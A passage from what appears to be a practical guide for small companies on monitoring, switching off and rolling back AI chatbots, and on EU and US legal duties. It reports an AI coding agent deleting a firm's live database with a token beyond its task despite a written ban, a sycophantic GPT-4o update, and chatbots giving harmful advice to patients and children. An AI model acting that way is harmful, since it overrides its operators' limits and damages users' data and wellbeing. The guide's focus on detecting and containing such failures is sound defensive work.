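False reports make it harder for the company to uphold premise 4. A guest could invent a promise to get a refund, or a competitor could send dozens of made-up complaints. The company can settle most such claims within minutes by checking the stored conversation. It shouldn't let a certain number of reports disable the assistant automatically, because anyone could then shut it down. But too much suspicion can lead a company to dismiss true reports. In the headline of TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA blames "bad actors", but *National Eating Disorder Association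 shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that a psychologist reproduced the problem by telling the chatbot, Tessa, that she had an eating disorder and asking how many calories to cut, much as a patient might.

User complaints are therefore probably the best way to detect failures that visibly harm or inconvenience users, including rare ones that a random sample would miss for months. They are a poor way to detect plausible falsehoods and harm to other people. Anthropic also warns that relying mainly on users to catch problems can hurt them, since they must experience a failure before they can report it.

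### When a feedback button is theatre

A feedback button is useful only if someone reads the conversations behind the clicks. The share of thumbs-up is no substitute, because few people click and those who do are not typical. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes such ratings as noisy, sparse and skewed towards simply accepting or rejecting an answer. One participant at the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. That bias makes satisfaction scores unreliable but helps reviewers find failures.

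The hotel company would get about 20 rated conversations a week at Nam and colleagues' rate. If half of those ratings are negative, the ten conversations can be included in the 15 suspicious ones that a colleague already reads, so the button adds no reading time. Some negative ratings will reflect only personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort critical comments from real conversations, and it classified 47.9 per cent as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest included requests such as one for a vegan version of a recipe.

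Annoyed replies are a more common signal. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of programmers' messages and found that about 7 per cent were negative. At that rate, about 280 of the hotel assistant's 4,000 weekly guest messages would be negative. That is too many to read, but they could help identify suspicious conversations.

A thumbs-down button that nobody follows up can be worse than no button, because a guest who clicks it may believe they have complained. The company should either read the conversations that guests mark thumbs-down or replace the button with the report link. A colleague can test the link once a month by sending a report from a private address and timing the response. If no person responds within the promised time, the link has the same problem as the button.

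### Weekly hours for complaints

Setting up the channel would take about four hours, or €160. Two hours would go to the form and to attaching conversations, one to the email address and phone messages, and one to the response levels and standard replies.

Suppose three reports arrive each week and take five minutes each, and one a month is serious and needs another 40 minutes. With a five-minute test every month, the work takes 22 hours a year, or about 25 minutes a week, and costs €880 a year. If the other factors are the same as for the weekly reading, the channel pays for itself when guests report about 29 per cent of the failures that the reading misses. Guests seem likely to report that share of wrong fees and lost bookings, but not of subtle errors. A team that can't spare 25 minutes a week should drop the thumbs buttons but keep the address and name someone to read what arrives there.

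## Switching off, rolling back and restoring

The deputy who answered the guest's complaint about the cancellation fee finished the whole repair in 45 minutes, because nobody had lost a room and the right page still existed. Harder cases need different remedies:

- A rollback returns the product to an earlier version that worked.
- An off switch disables the AI feature at once while the website and the booking system keep running.
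- A fallback is what guests get in the meantime, such as reception's phone number and the ordinary booking form.
- Restoring data means copying lost or altered records back from a backup.
- A recall deals with faulty goods that customers already have. A car maker asks owners to bring the car back, but a hotel company can't take back an answer, so it has to write to everyone who read it.

A rollback or an off switch protects only later guests. Going back to last week's prompt doesn't reinstate a single cancelled booking.

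### What the company can reverse

| What changed | Can the company reverse it? | Condition, or what remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, in minutes | It must have saved the earlier text |
| Documents | Yes | The search must stop returning the new version |
| Code and settings | Usually | The old code must still fit the current database |
| Model version | For a while | The provider must still offer it |
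| A guest's booking | Often | The room must still be free |
| Deleted data | Sometimes | A separate backup must exist |
| A message the guest has read | No | Send a correction |
| A promise | No | Keep it, or settle with the guest |
| A payment sent | Not alone | The recipient or the bank has to cooperate |

Organisations can easily overlook the model version, which they can roll back only until the provider retires the old one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a model is retired and requests to it fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose full name includes the date 29 September 2025, stopped working on Anthropic's API on 30 November 2026, 61 days after the announcement. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but on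 14 October 2026 it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice. A small deployer should therefore expect a forced change roughly once a year.

A company that waits until the old model's last day to switch can't go back if the new one turns out to be worse. If it switches within two weeks of receiving a 60-day notice, it can still return to the old version for about six weeks.

The switch may also require changes beyond the model name. Anthropic's October 2026 API version rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. The company should save the prompt, model name, API version and settings together, because an old prompt may not work with new settings.

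### How Microsoft's engineers repaired incidents

Chen and colleagues also examined how Microsoft's engineers ended severe generative AI incidents. They assigned each incident to one main type of repair.

| Repair | Share of incidents | Nearest equivalent at the hotel company |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% | Blocking one abusive guest |
| Self-recovery | 19.7% | Showing the fallback page until the provider's outage ends |
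| Rollback | 15.2% | Returning to last week's prompt |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Disabling the cancellation tool |
| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | None, because the provider runs the machines |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% | Rewording a prompt that the model handles badly |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Adding a check for the guest's confirmation |

Bugs in the code caused 21.5 per cent of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent of the incidents by changing the code. Writing, testing and releasing a fix takes too long while customers are waiting, so engineers often stopped the harm in a quicker way.

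A rollback fixes a fault only if the fault lies in something that changed since the earlier version. For example, a worn-out chip at the provider can turn answers into gibberish, and a customer who goes back to last week's prompt will still get gibberish. Infrastructure faults caused 27.2 per cent of the incidents and customers' incorrect use of the service caused 14.1 per cent, so Microsoft probably had no recent change of its own to undo in roughly four cases out of ten.

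The hotel company doesn't run its own chips and edits its product several times a week, so rollback would probably fix a larger share of its failures. But at 3.5 changes a week, any two-day period has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, so finding a change shortly before a fault is only weak evidence that the change caused it. Rolling back the prompt is still a good first step because it takes minutes. If the fault continues on the old version, the edit probably didn't cause it and the colleague can look elsewhere.

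### OpenAI's reversal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known rollback took days, even though the company owns its models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that the company released on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

The update's pre-launch tests had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

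Staff then watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

The hotel company can follow the same order by adding a sentence to the prompt at once, then testing the older version before going back to it. With a single small service, this should take minutes where OpenAI needed a day. But OpenAI's rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice, and the restored version was not permanent, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It had withdrawn the model once before and brought it back after some paying users asked for more time (OpenAI, 2026). A five-person company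 can't count on having that much influence.

### PocketOS

An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, an American firm, on 24 April 2026. The firm had no faulty version to roll back. Its founder gave his account on X the next day.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the product for testing. It found a login credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. To do so, it used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea it could delete anything else. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too, so a single request deleted both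 in nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then the businesses were working again, but with a database that lacked the last three months of data.

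Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion took effect immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, although he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also thought that the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster.

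The data was recovered that weekend. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say it took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* dates the announcement to Monday 27 April and describes the data as apparently complete. The OECD's machine-written summary still lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery, so a loss estimate based on that entry would be too high.

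Crane is the main source for the nine seconds and the details of the agent's task. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane also published what he calls a confession, which the agent generated when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The text quotes a rule against destructive commands, which suggests that a written ban was in place and did not stop the agent. It is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards that has little to do with how it arrived at the action.

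Other customers shouldn't expect the same rescue. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A customer with less publicity, persone950, asked for help in *Database Recovery* after a live database with no backup was deleted by mistake. Railway's support bot answered that the company doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions.

Similar accidents have happened since. Antipov's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. A Tom's Hardware headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, describes a finished season wiped from a production server.

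### When monitoring is too slow

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds, so only a safeguard set up beforehand could have stopped it.

One such safeguard is a limit on permissions. If the token had allowed only changes to domains, Railway's server would have refused the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons. Crane calls the rules in an agent's prompt "advisory, not enforcing", and in his own case they did not prevent the deletion.

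Another is a delay before a deletion takes effect. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers now have 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been well within the time allowed for undoing the deletion.

A 48-hour delay is too short to cover a weekend, though. A deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before a team that takes weekends off returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. Losing a whole database would trigger the alert for silence, but the team might not notice the loss of a rarely used volume until it was too late. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites every price in the database without deleting anything.

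Both measures suit the hotel assistant too. Besides checking that the guest owns the booking, the server can delay the effect of a cancellation. When a guest cancels a stay more than a week away, the server can keep the room off sale for 24 hours and email the guest a link to undo the cancellation. People tend to notice an email about a cancelled holiday, and the hotel loses only one day to resell the room. The hotel can also hold the refund for those 24 hours, since a payment is much easier to stop before it is sent.

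### The minimum mechanism

The hotel company keeps the system prompt, model name, settings and tool permissions in one file under version control, which records every version and who changed it. Returning to version 12 therefore restores all of these together. OpenAI's service for storing prompts let customers undo an edit without releasing new code, but OpenAI scheduled it to close on 30 November 2026. It now advises customers to keep prompts in their own application code, which gives them more control over testing and versions. If the company's server reloads the file whenever it changes, any colleague can still roll back a prompt without waiting for a programmer.

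The off switch is a single setting, or flag, that the server reads before every model call and again before it runs a tool. Both checks are necessary because conversations already open can go on changing bookings if the flag only hides the chat window. Two people should be able to change the flag from their phones. The flag won't stop someone who has stolen the API key, so the team has to revoke the key separately.

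The fallback page already exists because the spending limits need it, but somebody also has to answer the phone. If four in ten guests call instead of chatting, reception gets eight calls an hour, which take 40 minutes at five minutes each. Reception can manage that for a day but probably not for a week. A second model from another provider would keep the chat running, but the company would have to test every prompt on both models, so a team of five can leave this out.

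Backups should go every night to an account at a different company, with a password that isn't stored on any machine where a coding agent runs. The login that uploads them should be able to add files but not delete or overwrite them. Storage at the same host may not be separate enough. A contributor to the Railway forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* points out that a backup bucket inside a project disappears when somebody deletes the project, although the customer then has 48 hours to recover it.

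The backups should leave out the chat transcripts or expire within 30 days. Otherwise they preserve conversations that the company has promised to delete. The server can also email each hotel a nightly list of the next week's arrivals, which would have helped PocketOS's customers that Saturday morning.

### A timed drill

The team practises this scenario on a copy of the booking system. At ten on a Tuesday, a colleague releases version 13 of the prompt, and the assistant starts to cancel bookings when guests only ask about the fee. It wrongly cancels three bookings an hour, on top of the two that guests want to cancel. The total of five an hour is below the automatic limit of eight, so the assistant keeps running. A guest complains at two in the afternoon.

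| Minutes | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Turn off the flag, then open the chat on a private phone | The fallback page appears and the cancellations stop |
| 2–10 | Return to version 12 and run the reference test set | The score is normal |
| 10–30 | List the cancellations under version 13 and read each conversation | 12 of the 20 were wrong |
| 30–60 | Repair the 12 bookings | Ten are back, but two rooms have new guests |
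| 60–75 | Write to all 12 guests and phone the two without a room | Both accept a similar room |
| 75–80 | Turn on the flag and try one cancellation | The assistant asks for confirmation |

The two resold rooms were for stays within the week, which the 24-hour delay doesn't cover.

The colleague should repair the 12 bookings one at a time. This works only if the tool saves the old dates, room and price before it changes anything. Restoring last night's backup would recover all 12 bookings, but it would also undo every booking, payment and genuine cancellation since midnight. A full restore makes sense only if most of the data is gone or wrong.

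Timing the drill shows which step needs work. If nobody can find the flag and the team waits two hours for a programmer, the assistant wrongly cancels six more bookings. A colleague who didn't build the system should do the drill from one page of instructions. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved incidents faster when a written guide existed, though this may be partly because teams write guides for familiar faults.

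After the drill, a programmer adds the check for the guest's confirmation to the server's code if it is still missing.

Restoring a backup needs its own test. Twice a year, a colleague loads the latest copy into an empty database, checks that recent bookings are there and records how long the restore took. An empty database is safer for this test than the live system. On Railway, for instance, restoring a volume backup removes every newer backup and works only within the same project and environment. A backup that the company can load elsewhere avoids both problems.

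### Weekly hours for switching off and restoring

Setting this up would take the hotel company about nine hours, or €360:

- two hours to put the prompt and settings under version control;
- two hours for the flag;
- three hours for the backups and the list of arrivals;
- two hours for the instruction sheet and a first drill.

After that, two drills a year with two people take a little over five hours, two restore tests take two hours, and six real rollbacks at 20 minutes each take another two. Checking for retirement notices takes five minutes a month, and a script can do part of it because OpenAI's API lists the shutdown dates of its models. The total is just over ten hours a year, or 12 minutes a week. Including €5 a month for storage, the yearly cost is about €475.

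If each wrongly cancelled booking costs €150, switching off in two minutes instead of two hours saves about €900, and the practice pays for itself if one such emergency happens about every two years. This estimate excludes the loss of the whole database, which could end the company. A team with only one free afternoon should build the flag and the separate backup first.

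## What model providers, the law and official guidance ask of small deployers

A company with three hours a week for monitoring may hope that someone else already does part of the work. The model provider processes every request, and governments have started to require monitoring by law.

### Can a small company leave monitoring to the provider?

Leaving monitoring to the model provider seems reasonable for three reasons. A provider such as OpenAI or Google receives every message that reaches its model, so it can see what goes wrong. It employs specialists and runs automatic filters, so it can recognise harm better than a five-person team with other duties. It can also cut off a dangerous product at once, which protects that product's users. If all of this holds, a small deployer's own checks add little.

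One test case is Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy of Singapore, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG warned in its toy report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), that AI toys can have disturbing conversations. According to Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*, Kumma running on GPT-4o gave the testers kissing tips and, after simple but persistent prompting, explained sexual fetishes and asked which would be the most fun to explore. On a model from the French company Mistral AI, it explained where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. Some of the sexual conversations lasted more than ten minutes (Combs, 2025).

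OpenAI suspended FoloToy one day after PIRG's report, according to the December 2025 news story *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys and announced a company-wide safety audit, then resumed sales after what it called a full week of review. R. J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that a week seemed "on the short side". PIRG retested Kumma in December and found that it no longer explained matches or fetishes.

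The first premise, that the provider sees the traffic, is only partly true here. The conversations on GPT-4o must have passed through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI couldn't see those on Mistral's model, which included the instructions for lighting a match. A provider also can't see what happens outside its model, which for the hotel assistant includes the booking system and the fee a guest pays in July.

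The second premise is weaker. Veltman (2025), in *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its rules bind every developer who uses its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". Yet the suspension followed the testers' report, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI had noticed the problem first. The problem was harder to detect than it may seem, because a conversation about fetishes may be acceptable in a product for adults. The harm depended on who was listening, which the provider can tell only from the developer's instructions or clues in the conversation.

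The Kumma bear case shows that a provider can miss long and serious failures in a product whose users are children. A single case can't show how often providers miss such failures. Newspapers don't report it when a provider quietly stops a harmful product, so public cases will make provider monitoring look weaker than it is, as they do for companies' own monitoring.

The third premise has more support. OpenAI acted within a day and, unlike any consumer group, could cut off every FoloToy toy at once, including those already sold. But FoloToy could switch to another provider's model, and when sales resumed it was unclear which model the toys used. The retest suggests that the product improved, and only FoloToy could make that improvement. If a company's only failing is that it didn't notice one abusive customer, a suspension also cuts off service to all its other customers.

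### What providers offer, and what they miss

Providers offer deployers some help with misuse. OpenAI, for example, has a free moderation service that scores text for categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. The hotel company's server could send it every message and reply, then block or flag the worst. OpenAI also accepts a safety identifier, a code for each user of the deployer's product. If the hotel company sends the pseudonymous user code from its own records, OpenAI can trace abuse to one guest without having to treat the whole account as the offender. This works only if each guest keeps the same code, and anyone who steals the key can invent as many codes as they like.

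Usage policies list what a provider forbids, but they are a poor guide to what a deployer's customers need. For example, a hotel's AI product can give a customer a false cancellation rule without breaking any policy. The answer contains no violence or sexual content, and only someone who knows the hotel's current terms can tell that it is wrong.

Of the eight failures that can affect the hotel assistant, a provider could plausibly help with four. It can filter some harmful content, notice a sudden jump in a key's use, announce an outage and test its own model changes. That help may come late, and a provider may refuse to refund charges made with a stolen key, as some victims have found. The company has to deal with the other four itself: wrong answers, discounts that a guest talks the assistant into, wrongly cancelled bookings and leaked records.

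The company should still turn on the free tools, because doing so takes only an hour or two. It should also make sure that the provider's warnings reach two people, so that someone still sees a notice about a policy violation if one of them has left the company.

### Who counts as a provider under EU law

The EU AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than the software industry does. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. It defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority.

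A company can therefore rent its model from OpenAI and still be the provider of the chatbot it builds on that model. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name can be both provider and deployer. The five-person company in the running example is probably the provider of its assistant, and the hotels that use it are probably deployers.

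Some duties already apply to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists customer support chatbots among the systems covered and expects agents that make bookings to disclose whom they act for. A line above the chat such as "You are talking to the AI assistant of the Hotel Miramar" should do both. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

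A related duty requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, with exceptions for tools such as standard editing aids. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A chatbot company needs to check whether this duty also covers its chatbot's replies.

Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. In July the EU softened this duty through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. For a team of five, an instruction sheet and a practice drill seem a sensible way to meet the duty.

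Privacy law sets the tightest deadline. As Mumtaz and colleagues summarise it, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours and, in some cases, to notify the people affected. If a company learns at 6 p.m. on a Friday that strangers can read its transcripts, it has until 6 p.m. on Monday. If the hotels are legally responsible for the data and the company only handles it for them, the company must alert the hotels without delay so they can report in time.

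### High-risk systems

The AI Act's demanding monitoring duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The page does not list chatbots that answer questions about breakfast and move bookings.

For a deployer of a high-risk system, the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out these duties, among others:

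- follow the provider's instructions for use, and monitor the system on the basis of them;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as the deployer controls them;
- if the system may present a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay;
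- after a serious incident, immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A wrong €90 fee for one guest would not normally qualify.

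Providers of high-risk systems have the heavier duty of post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs correction. Under the NIST survey's definition, collecting data is enough, but the EU definition also requires someone to review it, so an unread log would not qualify.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms that both dates cover deployers' duties. Articles written before July may still give the old deadline.

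The amended Act gives small firms some relief. It lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form of quality management, previously open only to microenterprises. By 2 September 2027 the Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. But Article 26 contains no exemption by size, so a deployer with five employees will have the same basic duties as one with 5,000. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. Small deployers of hiring software will still have to meet their duties under the Act when the delay ends.

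A company can also move into the high-risk category with a system it already uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. This could happen if the hotel company let its assistant rank applicants for reception jobs. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

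The six-month rule would also conflict with the company's retention policy. If the logs held full conversations, the company would be storing about 26,000 at any time. Under the earlier assumptions about leaks, the expected loss would be €650 a year, compared with €270 if the company deleted most conversations after 30 days. This is a reason to keep a hiring tool's logs separate from guests' chats.

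### American rules on companion chatbots

In the United States, the state laws most likely to surprise a small deployer cover companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain something like a relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with such laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's and Oregon's start on 1 January, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

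New York's first chatbot law has applied since 5 November 2025. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that it requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly disclose that the user is talking to AI. California's SB 243 has similar rules. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) adds that SB 243 requires operators to publish their self-harm protocol and, from 1 July 2027, to report annually to the state.

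A weekly reading can't satisfy such a duty, because a message about suicide needs an immediate response, even at two in the morning. The maker of a companion app therefore has to screen every message automatically, and a provider's moderation service is an obvious place to start.

A small company can still be liable under state chatbot laws, even if it bought its chatbot from someone else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims interprets "operator" in California's law as any entity that deploys a covered chatbot, even if a third party built or manages it. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, anyone injured by a violation can sue. Orrick notes that Oregon and Washington let individuals sue for statutory damages, which are amounts fixed by law.

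The rules for children are about to become stricter, and a two-person startup with a talking toy faces far more work than the hotel company. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen kinds of unsafe companion feature for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. Violations could lead to damages, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Companies will also have to check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). In September California passed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit.

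### Which business chatbots fall outside

Washington's law excludes chatbots used for business functions such as customer service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes similar exclusions in California for customer service, internal research and operational use, but raises the question of whether repeated chats with the same customer could count as a sustained relationship. A hotel assistant that remembers a regular guest's room preference seems unlikely to count, but the risk is greater if it has a name and a backstory and asks about the guest's divorce.

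| Product | EU high-risk duties | EU duty to disclose AI | US companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking assistant | No | Yes | Excluded in California and Washington |
| Chatbot that helps staff search company documents | No | Yes, unless it is obvious | Excluded in California |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Only if people converse with it | No |
| Talking toy or virtual friend | Possibly, through product safety law | Yes, unless it is obvious | Probably |

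Deployers that fall outside these laws still face ordinary liability. Air Canada, for example, had to pay compensation for a false answer from its chatbot, a plain customer service tool.

### Guidance that one person could follow

Official guidance can be useful even where no duty applies, though much of it gives a small team goals but no methods for meeting them. The table compares four documents. Its entries for the British code and the NIST framework follow summaries by the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre and Mumtaz and colleagues.

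| Document | What it asks after launch | Level of detail | Could one person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man incident guidance | Log, classify, contain, investigate, recover and rehearse | Concrete steps for each type of incident | Mostly |
| British AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | Keep incident and recovery plans, and monitor the system's behaviour | Requirements | Yes, with a short plan |
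| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Monitor, respond, communicate and withdraw systems when needed | General aims, all voluntary | Yes, but the person has to invent the method |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Monitor, keep logs, name overseers and report incidents | Binding duties that depend on the provider's instructions | Only if those instructions are good |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's page is the most practical of the four. Its first step is to classify an incident as one of five types: exposed data, manipulation of the model through text, abuse of tools, unsafe handling of output or a compromised supplier. Severity then depends on whether anyone saw confidential data, whether the assistant changed any records, and whether the service is down, looping or running up costs.

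Each type has its own first step. For exposed data, the team disconnects the leaking source. For manipulation, it blocks the document or email that carries the hostile text. For abuse of tools, it can switch the assistant to read-only tools instead of turning it off. Hotel guests could then still ask about their bookings, but the assistant couldn't cancel them.

The page's main weakness is that none of its five types covers an answer that is merely wrong. An answer that quotes last year's cancellation rule exposes no data, changes no records and leaves the service running, so a colleague who followed the page literally might conclude that nothing had happened. Because the page is security guidance, a small deployer needs to add a sixth type for false or harmful answers, and the first step should be to send a correction to everyone who read them.

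### Is compliance paperwork theatre?

A regulator can check in minutes whether a company has a monitoring policy, but finding out whether anyone follows it takes much longer. Companies therefore have a reason to spend their time on the document, even when it doesn't improve their monitoring. If a five-person company copies a 30-page policy from the internet, it uses up an afternoon and does nothing to protect its guests. Mumtaz and colleagues connect their findings with an older criticism that the number of AI policies grows while practice stays the same.

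Defenders of such duties can answer that a good one forces a company to settle questions it would otherwise leave open. The privacy association IAPP observes that teams often cite an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It does not accept this as a control, and asks for a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

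Most of these items change a factor in the formula for the value of a practice. A named reviewer raises *t*, the chance that someone sees the signal in time, and authority raises *a*, the chance that this person can act. In the earlier example, a colleague's weekly check averted a loss of €2,430 a year even though it lapsed for about five weeks. If one written line names a deputy who does the check in those weeks, *t* rises from 0.9 to nearly 1 and the averted loss rises to about €2,700. The line is then worth €270 a year, but only if the deputy knows that the document exists.

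This criticism is fair for only some paperwork. A company can test its own by asking the named person to open the last conversation they reviewed and to turn off the assistant on a test copy. If the person can do both within five minutes, the document describes real practice.

### What the 480 incidents show about compliance

The study of 480 incidents is weaker evidence that monitoring and compliance go together than it first appears, because its scoring favoured incidents that companies detected themselves. Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring duty in 21 of the 24 self-detected incidents, compared with about 24 of the other 456. They calculate that a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, but that calculation does not correct for the bias in the scoring.

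Even a perfectly fair score would not show whether monitoring causes better compliance. A company with a compliance department may have both good monitoring and good records because of the department, in which case a small firm that bought only the monitoring software would not get the same result. The researchers acknowledge this, yet they also use the 24 cases to project that compliance could rise from below 10 to above 85 per cent if everyone monitored internally. They call this an association, and 24 unusual cases can't support a stronger claim.

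The study's incidents date from 2020 to 2026, but the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The study therefore measures whether public reports mention something resembling a future duty, not whether companies obeyed a law. Privacy law did apply, but the reports gave too little detail to judge 92.2 per cent of the 219 relevant incidents under it.

In the same figures, outsiders found 24 of the roughly 45 incidents that showed some sign of the required monitoring, or just over half. The number of incidents is small and the scoring crude, but the result suggests that a complaints address is still useful to a company that has a monitoring policy.

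### One page for the hotel company

For an ordinary chatbot, the useful parts of these requirements and guidance fit on one page. The page names the person responsible and a deputy, and states when either of them may turn off the assistant without asking. It lists the contacts at the provider and at each hotel, the data protection authority's reporting form and the 72-hour deadline for reporting. It records how long the company keeps conversations and where guests see the notice that they are talking to AI.

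Writing the page and setting up the notice and the provider's free tools would take about four hours, or €160. Spending an hour every quarter to test the contacts and check for changes in the law costs another €160 a year. The company should also review the page before it gives the assistant a new purpose, because a feature that ranks job applicants or offers lonely guests companionship could bring duties that don't apply to a booking assistant.
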